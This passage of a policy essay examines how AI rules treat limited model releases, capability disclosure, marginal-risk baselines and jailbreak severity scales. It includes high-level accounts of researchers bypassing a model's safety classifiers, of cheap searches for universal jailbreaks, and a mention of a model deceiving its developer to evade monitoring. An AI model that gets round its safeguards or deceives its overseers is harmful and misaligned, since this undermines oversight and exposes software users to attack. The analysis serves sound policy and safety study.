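The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" can include events inside the company, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without deceiving its developer in this way, the incident would count only if it caused death or injury, or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, which for property means more than a billion dollars.

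The European Commission, by contrast, considers a model placed on the market if its developer uses it internally in a process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, a European bank might train its own general-purpose model and use it to decide who gets a loan. No customer sends the model requests, but the bank would probably have placed it on the market because its decisions could affect applicants' rights. This fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of placing on the market, since the bank hasn't supplied the model to anyone.

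Suppose instead that a developer's staff run a powerful model on clients' software and send each client a list of flaws. The clients get much of what Mythos Preview's partners got, but never have access to the model itself. If some clients are in the EU, the Commission would probably consider the model placed on the market, because the service couldn't exist without it. In California, the developer would have a good argument that it hadn't deployed the model, since it made only the results available.

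This makes California's definition easier to apply but also easier to avoid. A company that wants to delay its transparency report could sell a model's work instead of access to the model. The EU's approach covers such a business but leaves companies to decide which internal processes are "essential". For instance, if a company's programmers use an unreleased model to write code for its chatbot, the chatbot might depend on the model heavily or hardly at all.

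### Thirty days before what?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under it, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". They would then work with the government to choose the partners.

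An earlier draft, from May, instead counted back from public release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers would have shared their models at least 90 days before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the draft's limit as up to 90 days and reports that some in the industry had wanted 14.

The final order's 30-day period could give the government a model sooner than the May draft's 90-day period, because it is counted back from partners' access rather than public release. Suppose a developer plans to admit partners on 1 September and the public on 1 December. The government would get access on 2 August under the final order, but on 2 September under the May draft, the day after the partners. If the developer planned to admit partners and the public on the same day, the May draft would have given the government access 60 days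 earlier than the final order.

The order uses "release" for access given only to selected organisations, so by its usage Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April. It doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partner stage and launches directly to the public. The sensible reading is that the government would get access before the public launch, but the text mentions only partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to require a licence for publishing or releasing models. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer's offer of two days to the government would still fit the wording.

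Officials had completed the framework by early August but shared the details only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be. People Axios interviewed about White House briefings said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. It is therefore unclear whether the framework covers a model during a hosted preview if the developer posts the weights three weeks later, as Mistral did with Large 4.

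Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of cyber capability. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a particular model should have gone through the process. In September, a source told Axios that the working definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

The major developers also have agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that these three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access before public release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier deals. These agreements use public release as the reference point, so a model with fifty invited users could still count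 as pre-release.

The two arrangements may also give the government different versions of a model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that, under the framework, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. But developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). A launch-ready version shows officials what customers will get, while a version without safeguards gives a better idea of what someone could do after a jailbreak.

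If the government uses a model for its own work during those 30 days, it might count as a customer under California law. If an agency only tests the model, the developer hasn't deployed it. But the order also directs officials to help agencies get covered models for cyber defence. An agency that scans its own network with the model is using it much as Anthropic's partners did, so the developer could owe a transparency report before any private partner has access.

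### From staff to paying customers

The table follows one powerful closed model as its developer gives more people access. It assumes that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that the developer is large and based in the United States, and that every stage after evaluator access includes some users in the EU.

| Who has access | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US executive order and voluntary agreements |
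|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Usually not on the market, but the notice of systemic risk is probably due. **Unsettled:** which internal processes are "essential" to a service | Not deployed. The risk framework and reports on internal use already apply | Not released. The developer may ask whether the model is covered |
| Outside evaluators | Probably not on the market. **Unsettled:** whether paid testing is a commercial supply | Not deployed if evaluation is the primary purpose | Government testing can begin. **Unsettled:** whether a private evaluator is a "trusted partner" |
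| Fifty partners | On the market, so documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary are due | Deployed, so a transparency report is due | Released to partners. The government's period of up to 30 days comes before this |
| Open waitlist | On the market once the developer admits someone in the EU | Deployed once the developer admits someone | **Unsettled:** whether people from a waitlist count as trusted partners |
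| Paying public | Already on the market, so existing duties continue | Another report is due if the developer has substantially modified the model | Publicly released. CAISI's pre-release testing comes before this |

Opening a waitlist does not by itself place a model on the market or deploy it, because people on the waitlist have no access yet. A company could announce a waitlist of any length and have no new obligations until it admitted the first customer.

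Most of the legal duties in the EU and California already apply by the time fifty partners have access to the model. The public launch may change little legally, though it attracts far more attention.

### How wider access followed Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the full version of Mythos to more organisations, still choosing which ones to admit, and in June it opened Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos but had safeguards intended to stop it from finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government restricted exports of both models soon afterwards, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks, according to Techzine.

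The public therefore got a model of this class without all of its capabilities. The EU and California tests apply to models, so neither distinguishes between a customer with every function and one who can't use the most dangerous ones. June is a reasonable date for when the public got a Mythos-class model, but if Fable 5's safeguards worked, its launch didn't give the public Mythos's cyber capabilities.

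OpenAI also delayed a full public launch that summer. Techzine reported that the company was releasing the GPT-5.6 family in stages, apparently because the restrictions on Anthropic's models had alarmed it. As with GPT-2, a staged release leaves several possible release dates, even if the model never changes.

### Settling a forecast

A forecasting question about whether a company will "release" a model leaves room for dispute if it doesn't define the term, as with Mistral's preview of Large 4. Sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket settle each question by its resolution rules, which may have to cover closed betas, waitlists and launches limited to a few countries.

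Whether hosted or invitation-only access counts as release depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A narrow rule could require that any adult be able to use the model without the developer's approval, while a broad one could require only that one outside customer has access.

| What has happened by the deadline | At least one outside customer can use it | Any adult can use it without approval |
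|---|---|---|
| 200 companies are in a closed beta | Yes | No |
| A waitlist is open, but nobody on it has access | No | No |
| The developer has admitted 5,000 people from the waitlist | Yes | No |
| Anyone in the United States can sign up, but nobody elsewhere | Yes | Unclear unless the rule names a place |
| Anyone could sign up last week, but the developer has since withdrawn the model | Depends on whether past access counts | Depends on whether past access counts |

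A rule can avoid the regional problem by requiring access in at least one named country. The last row needs a rule that specifies whether the model must still be available on the deadline. A model that the developer opened and then withdrew, as happened with Fable 5, would count under "will have become available by 30 June" but not under "will be available on 30 June".

The rule also has to identify the model. Suppose someone asked in April 2026 whether the public would be able to use Mythos by the end of June. One forecaster could argue that Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards, and another that it didn't count because Anthropic had given it a different name and still restricted Mythos itself. If the question is about dangerous capabilities, the rule should specify a test that the public version has to pass, because companies can choose any name they like.

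The one-customer rule is better for forecasting when a developer will consider a model ready for outside use, and in California it roughly matches when the first transparency report is due. The any-adult rule is better for forecasting when a model will affect schools or small businesses. A forecaster interested in both could ask a separate question about each.

### Should a large limited release count as public?

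One reason to treat a large limited release as public is that the developer has to trust everyone it admits. If each organisation independently had an illustrative 1% chance of letting an outsider use the model in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse among 50 organisations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion, it would be about 87%. Each organisation may also have thousands of employees. A few outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos Preview.

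Outsiders can also benefit from a model without permission to use it. Techzine reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using tens of thousands of illicit accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. A competitor could copy a model in limited release the same way if one partner collected answers on a similar scale and passed them on.

The usual reply is that a developer can identify the users of a hosted model and revoke their access. A developer with fifty partners knows who they are, can check its logs for unusual activity, and can cut off one partner without affecting the others. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users at once.

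The Alibaba allegation is weaker evidence against invitation-only access than it first appears, because tens of thousands of illicit accounts could probably blend in with the users of a service open to everyone but would be much more obvious in a programme with 200 known organisations. One dishonest partner could still do a lot of copying through its own account.

However, a developer can't revoke access in response to a problem until it notices one. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview reportedly had access from the day Anthropic announced the model. Users also keep any answers they saved before losing access, and one answer that reveals a serious flaw in widely used software may be enough to cause harm.

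The reply is therefore convincing for a small group of vetted organisations, especially if the developer monitors their use of the model, but much less so for a waitlist that admits almost everyone. A developer with 100,000 approved users may have a name and an email address for each of them, but it can't know most of them well enough to tell a real customer from someone using a stolen account.

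## Does announcing a capability release it?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let only a few organisations use the model and didn't publish details of most of the flaws. But anyone who read the announcement learned that an AI model could find such flaws, which might encourage someone else to build one.

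### Details, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorts harmful information partly by the form in which it spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, working code that exploits an unpatched flaw in a web browser would be a data hazard.

An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. One example is the idea of training a model to imitate a rival's answers, since a competent AI laboratory can work out how to do it from a one-sentence description.

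An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something potent, even if it is already known. A malicious person has many possible ways to do harm and doesn't know which would work best, so a hint can save a long search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) disclosed that the model had found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but didn't name the program. Attackers already knew that such programs could have flaws, but the disclosure may have persuaded some of them to look there.

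Patent law has no equivalent of an attention hazard. Once a library has catalogued a thesis, the law treats it as public, and a newspaper article about it doesn't make it any more so. But if the thesis describes something dangerous, the article could do more harm than the library copy because it draws attention to the danger.

Keeping quiet can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He illustrates the appeal of secrets with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

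### What each disclosure saves a rival

A developer can reveal a capability in stages, from a bare announcement to the working system. Each stage saves a rival some of the work of reproducing the capability.

| What the developer discloses | What it saves a rival | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The risk of spending years on something impossible | Almost everything |
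| A score, perhaps with the cost | Guesswork about how well it works and how much to budget | A method |
| The type of method | Time on approaches that don't work | The details, which may take many experiments |
| Sample outputs | Effort in working out what success looks like; the samples may also serve as training examples | A way to produce new ones |
| The full method | Most of the design work and many failed experiments | Computing power, data and skilled staff |
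| The working system | Building anything | Hardware to run the weights, or an account if the system is hosted |

Scores and costs can be more informative than they look. Carlini and colleagues reported spending less than $50 on the run that found their most serious flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. However, they couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed, and the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. A rival planning a similar search would need to know the larger figure.

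The table ranks disclosures by how much they help someone reproduce the capability, not by how dangerous they are. For example, a working exploit is only a single sample output, but it is all an attacker needs to break into the program it targets. The full method would be less convenient for that attacker, who would still have to run it, but more useful to someone who wants to break into many programs.

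### How Anthropic reported flaws it couldn't describe

When Carlini and colleagues wrote about the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 99% were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers before software maintainers could respond, so the team published mostly scores and general descriptions.

In one test, Mythos Preview was run on about a thousand open-source projects, and the worst crash it could cause was graded on a scale from one to five. It caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two. In ten cases it reached level five, complete control of how a program runs. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused one crash at level three. Readers of these results learned how dangerous Mythos Preview was without getting the means to attack those ten programs.

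Outsiders couldn't check most of these results, but Anthropic hired security contractors to review the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. This is useful evidence that the flaws were real, though the contractors worked for Anthropic.

The team also published 15 cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from private files. Eight files contained demonstrations of attacks and seven contained written reports. The files covered web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software, among other things. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the file behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the post, the deadline would have been 20 August.

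### How a hash proves possession

A hash lets someone prove later that they had a file on a certain date, without showing it to anyone in the meantime. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic saves its report on a flaw as a file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3-224, a public formula that turns any file into a code of 56 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one.
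3. It publishes the code and keeps the file private.
4. Once disclosure is safe, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the published file through the same formula and check that the codes match.

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the file. There are 2²²⁴ possible codes, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷, so trying files at random until one matches is hopeless. Anthropic also can't realistically swap in a different file later, because even preparing two files with the same code in advance would have taken about 2¹¹² attempts, or 5 × 10³³.

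A hash hides a file well only if people can't guess the contents. If the file contained only the name of one of 500 well-known programs, an attacker could hash each name and see which matched. A long technical report is much harder to guess, and adding a random string to a short file solves the problem.

A hash proves very little until its owner reveals the file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their files could have been empty. Even a genuine report wouldn't prove that the model, rather than a human researcher, had found the flaw. Readers also need independent evidence of the date, such as an archived copy of the page, because the publisher can edit the original. Anthropic edited this page two days later to update the list of authors.

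Someone could also cheat by publishing many hashes and revealing only the convenient files. For example, a forecaster could publish hashes of two files, one predicting that a share price will rise and another predicting that it will fall, then reveal whichever was right. Anthropic made this harder by committing to release every document on its list, so people would notice if one never appeared.

A developer can instead let a few people read the private material. Anthropic redacted parts of its public report on the risk that Mythos Preview might exploit or tamper with the systems of an organisation using it. Its technical staff could read the redacted text, and it planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Reviewers can judge whether an argument is good, which a hash can't show, but the public has to trust them.

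### 722 manuscripts from an unavailable model

OpenAI did almost the reverse with its mathematical results, publishing the outputs in full while withholding the model. In August 2026, it announced ten results from GPT-6 Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about a month before it began to release the model. According to that announcement, an unreleased model had also found the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that OpenAI shared in May.

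The October release was much larger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave its newer model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

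The manuscripts are public by almost any standard. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced them on the company's website and linked to the files on GitHub, and International Business Times Australia reports that they have an open-source licence. Readers quickly tested them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check.

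Checking a proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof or how much help it had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing prompts and computing costs. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

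The model's success rate is also uncertain. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family can contain several results, and OpenAI published only those it considered significant enough.

Rivals might have learned something about the method from the missing prompts. OpenAI did publish the prompt behind another of its AI proofs. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of that prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort.

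Publishing all of Mythos Preview's outputs would have been far more dangerous than publishing proofs, because each working exploit among them could do harm by itself.

### When publication helps defenders more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a way to weigh these dangers against the benefits. Publishing research can help some people misuse it and help others prevent misuse, and which effect is larger depends on several factors.

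Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered its contents anyway or lack the skill and resources to use them. Defenders gain most if the knowledge leads to an effective protection that they can quickly spread to everyone at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too many of their ideas about publication from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can fix it and send out an update. Some kinds of AI misuse may have no such fix. If a paper explains how to generate more persuasive scam messages, a software update can't make the people who receive them harder to persuade.

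Their argument supports different answers for different parts of the Mythos announcement. The general news gave attackers a reason to try AI tools, but it also gave companies a reason to install updates faster and search their own software for flaws. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to start with models they could already use, such as Opus 4.6. Details of an unpatched flaw would have helped attackers at once, while most defenders could have done little until a patch existed.

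### Is knowing that it's possible most of the battle?

Bostrom writes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will replicate it. This is weaker than the claim, which people sometimes make, that the hardest part is over once a rival knows something can be done. He also thinks that a general idea may be enough guidance for "a suitably prepared developer", a description that excludes most people.

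OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a good test of the claim. On 1 September 2026, the company's researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven mathematical problems. They set their new model to work on those still open. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the system had a proof that the equations can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years.

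The rumour, which concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, was at least partly wrong. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's viscosity, but OpenAI had believed that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. The rumour therefore mainly persuaded OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was worth attempting, which it could do without being true. This explanation fits Sutherland's view that a reputation for difficulty can put mathematicians off a problem.

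But hardly anyone else who heard the rumour could have done the same. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the effort on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces). OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company also had a model considerably more capable than any it had released. It had begun training that model on 28 August and was impressed by its results, so it might well have tried the same problems soon even without the rumour.

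Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether the company knew more than that a solution might exist. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method, Scientific American reports. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, though it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI also knew the type of method, and the case is weaker evidence of what an announcement alone can do. But two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach that the AI used, so OpenAI's system could have reached it without drawing on the pair's work.

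Tests of Mythos Preview provide clearer evidence that knowing something is possible often isn't enough to do it. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences for both models. Opus 4.6 nearly always failed even though it had the details of the flaws, which is far more than any announcement would contain.

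Someone who read about this result but had only Opus 4.6 would therefore have gained little. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on private laboratory records, rivals without comparable records might not be able to match it even if they knew the full method.

People with a strong enough model need less skill of their own. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The model could also write exploits for flaws that maintainers had already fixed, using only a public reference number and the record of the fix. Each of these would once have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. As more people get models this capable, short announcements and vague hints will give away more than they did in April 2026.

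## When is a capability already available elsewhere?

Developers often defend a release by arguing that people can already get the same capability elsewhere. If anyone can find a dangerous fact with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger. Researchers call the added danger "marginal risk" and measure it against a baseline of what people can do with existing tools and information.

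Suppose 1,000 people want to break into company networks in a year, and 20 of them would succeed with existing tools, while 23 would succeed with a new model. If they all switch to the new model, its users will carry out 23 break-ins, but its marginal risk is only three additional break-ins, because the other 20 would have happened even if the model had been withheld.

The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on what the baseline includes. It could include only books and websites, or add hacking tools, or add every other AI model as well. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treated the choice of baseline as an open question that companies might need to settle together.

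### A baseline without other AI models

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include, for example, a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude).

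Legislators added this exclusion while the bill was on its way through, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

The exclusion covers only information, so a developer can't rely on it when a model carries out a cyberattack itself, even if a textbook describes the method. For information, the test is accessibility, as in patent law, but the law has no rule about how hard the public source may be to find.

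The words about foundation models matter most because they exclude other models from the baseline of what is already available. Suppose five companies' chatbots can all explain a dangerous laboratory procedure that no book or website describes. Under SB 53, each company still has to count the risk. If the baseline included other models, each company could cite the other four, and none would have to count a risk that the five had created together.

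The objection is that blocking an answer may achieve little while a company's rivals still give it. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found some support for this in July 2026, when it tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a risk area. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those two above $14,200.

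Someone refused by Fable 5 can try Grok. A baseline of available capabilities that includes Grok accurately describes that person's options, at least for anything Grok can do. But it also lets the company with the weakest safeguards lower the standard for everyone else.

SB 53 can reasonably take the stricter approach because it doesn't forbid developers from releasing a risky model. A developer that counts a risk it didn't add has to spend time assessing that risk and describing how it manages it, but can still release the model. If a regulator could block a release on the same basis, the developer would have a much stronger case for taking its competitors' models into account.

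The table compares the two baselines. The software flaws in it are assumed to be extremely serious, because most flaws are far too minor to pose a catastrophic risk.

| What the model outputs | Does SB 53 exclude the risk? | Is it already available if other AI models count? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that hundreds of websites explain | Yes | Yes |
| A flaw that no website describes but several public models can find | No | Yes |
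| A flaw that a free scanning tool would find, though nobody has published it | Unclear, because anyone could produce the information but nobody has written it down | Yes |
| An attack plan assembled from facts in forty technical papers | Depends on whether the papers are "substantially similar" to the plan | Depends on how much work the plan saves |
| A flaw that only this model can find | No | No |

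There may also be a loophole. If someone copies a chatbot's dangerous answer onto a blog, a court could treat either the blog or the foundation model that wrote the answer as the source. If courts chose the blog, any user could turn a model's output into public information, and the developer could then exclude the risk of the model repeating it. The phrase "other than a foundation model" suggests that legislators wanted to prevent this, but it doesn't settle which source counts.

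### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak had given people anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed account, though from a company that wanted its product back on sale:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.
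- **12 June:** The government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspended both for everyone.
- **26 June:** The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the export controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

Officials issued the order on national security grounds after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability.

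Anthropic replied with the baseline argument. It ran the same tasks on other models that the public could already use, all of them less capable than Fable 5, and reported these results:

| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the one exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
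| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | No result given by name | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | No result given by name | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | No result given by name | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | No result given by name | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | No result given by name | Yes |

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. If even Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration, an attacker had little need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get it.

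Anthropic also argued that the Amazon jailbreak technique unlocked only behaviour that it blocks as a precaution, and not the model's dangerous abilities. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

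### How far the comparison goes

The results are persuasive about the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but Anthropic's post omits how many attempts each model needed and whether the other models had hints about where to look. A model that receives ten lines of faulty code has a much easier task than one that has to search a million lines for them.

The tests also compared only what the jailbreak had produced so far, while the government had reason to worry about what it might produce next. A technique that reveals an easy vulnerability might later reveal a much harder one. Anthropic stated that this technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but a list of other models that matched a few outputs can't prove that by itself.

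The seriousness of a bypass also depends on what the safeguards restrict. Someone who completely bypasses Haiku 4.5's safeguards gets full use of a weak model, but someone who does the same to Fable 5 gets Mythos 5. Officials who heard of a bypass three days after launch could reasonably have feared that worse would follow, even if its first results were ordinary. That fear would justify a short suspension better than a long one, because each day of testing gave officials more evidence.

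The government said little publicly. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post on X by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick had earlier written to Anthropic that negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which also reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem Amazon had found. This suggests that officials wanted the bypass closed whether or not other models could do the same thing.

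The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, by Anthropic's measurement, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.8's own safeguards may refuse some of these requests. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension prevented little harm and the classifier added little security.

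According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The law firm Steptoe confirms in *The Weekly Inference* that CAISI tested the new filter, but Anthropic is the source for the favourable verdict. Steptoe adds that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

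Cybersecurity experts cited in Tech Brew's *A Fabled return* sided with Anthropic, calling the issue "significantly overblown". Tech Brew also noted that a Chinese model had just matched a leading US model on important cybersecurity benchmarks, which weakens the case for keeping foreigners away from the US one. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, was unsure what to make of the order. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

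The independent comments are useful, but they don't replace independently repeating the comparison tests. Anyone with accounts for the eight models and a copy of Amazon's report could do that.

### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so its customers never received the weights. The government still used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using it, including those living in the United States. The order implied that giving a foreigner access to a hosted model can count as an export, or at least that export law lets the government restrict that access.

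The order went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which did not restrict apps or APIs. Its provision on foreigners inside the country resembles the rule on deemed exports, but that rule usually concerns employers, who can check a person's immigration status before sharing technology. A chatbot company may know only a customer's email address and card number. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the order also cut off every American user.

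Fable 5 was open to everyone, but that did not protect it, because offering hosted access doesn't count as publishing a model's technology under the export regulations. If Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to copy and share, the regulations would probably no longer have covered them, and no order could have taken the model away from users within hours.

The order could not remove other countries' models from the baseline either. A user in Brazil who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could still use Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Of the eight models compared, Kimi K2.7 is the most relevant to a measure aimed at foreigners, because Washington could in principle have restricted the seven American models too.

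### Two scales for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic promised to develop one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) noted that the planned standard would cover a jailbreak's impact, not just whether someone could do it.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

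In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates jailbreaks from low to critical. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and has advised people not to rely on the framework before then.

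Both schemes cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and both use four axes. The Forum scores each axis from zero to three, while Anthropic's capability-gain axis goes up to four.

| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero for no gain. Four for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Zero if it is no better than existing models and tools. Three if the model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
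| Breadth, or scope: how many tasks it works for | Zero if it works on only a single vulnerability. Higher if it works on many targets or types of attack | Zero if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it. Three if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment: how much effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique | Low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. High if it works on the first or second try | Zero if an expert has to steer it. Three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
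| Discoverability, or ease of discovery: how easily an attacker can get the technique | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Full marks if it is public or very easy to find | Zero if finding it takes heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure. Three if anyone can look it up |

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without being scored on the other three axes. Under the Forum's version, according to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating, even if it is broad, easy to use and well known.

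The Forum's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell this as a service, so the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain unless it produced a better attack than those already for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that the company should handle it through its usual policies and security procedures.

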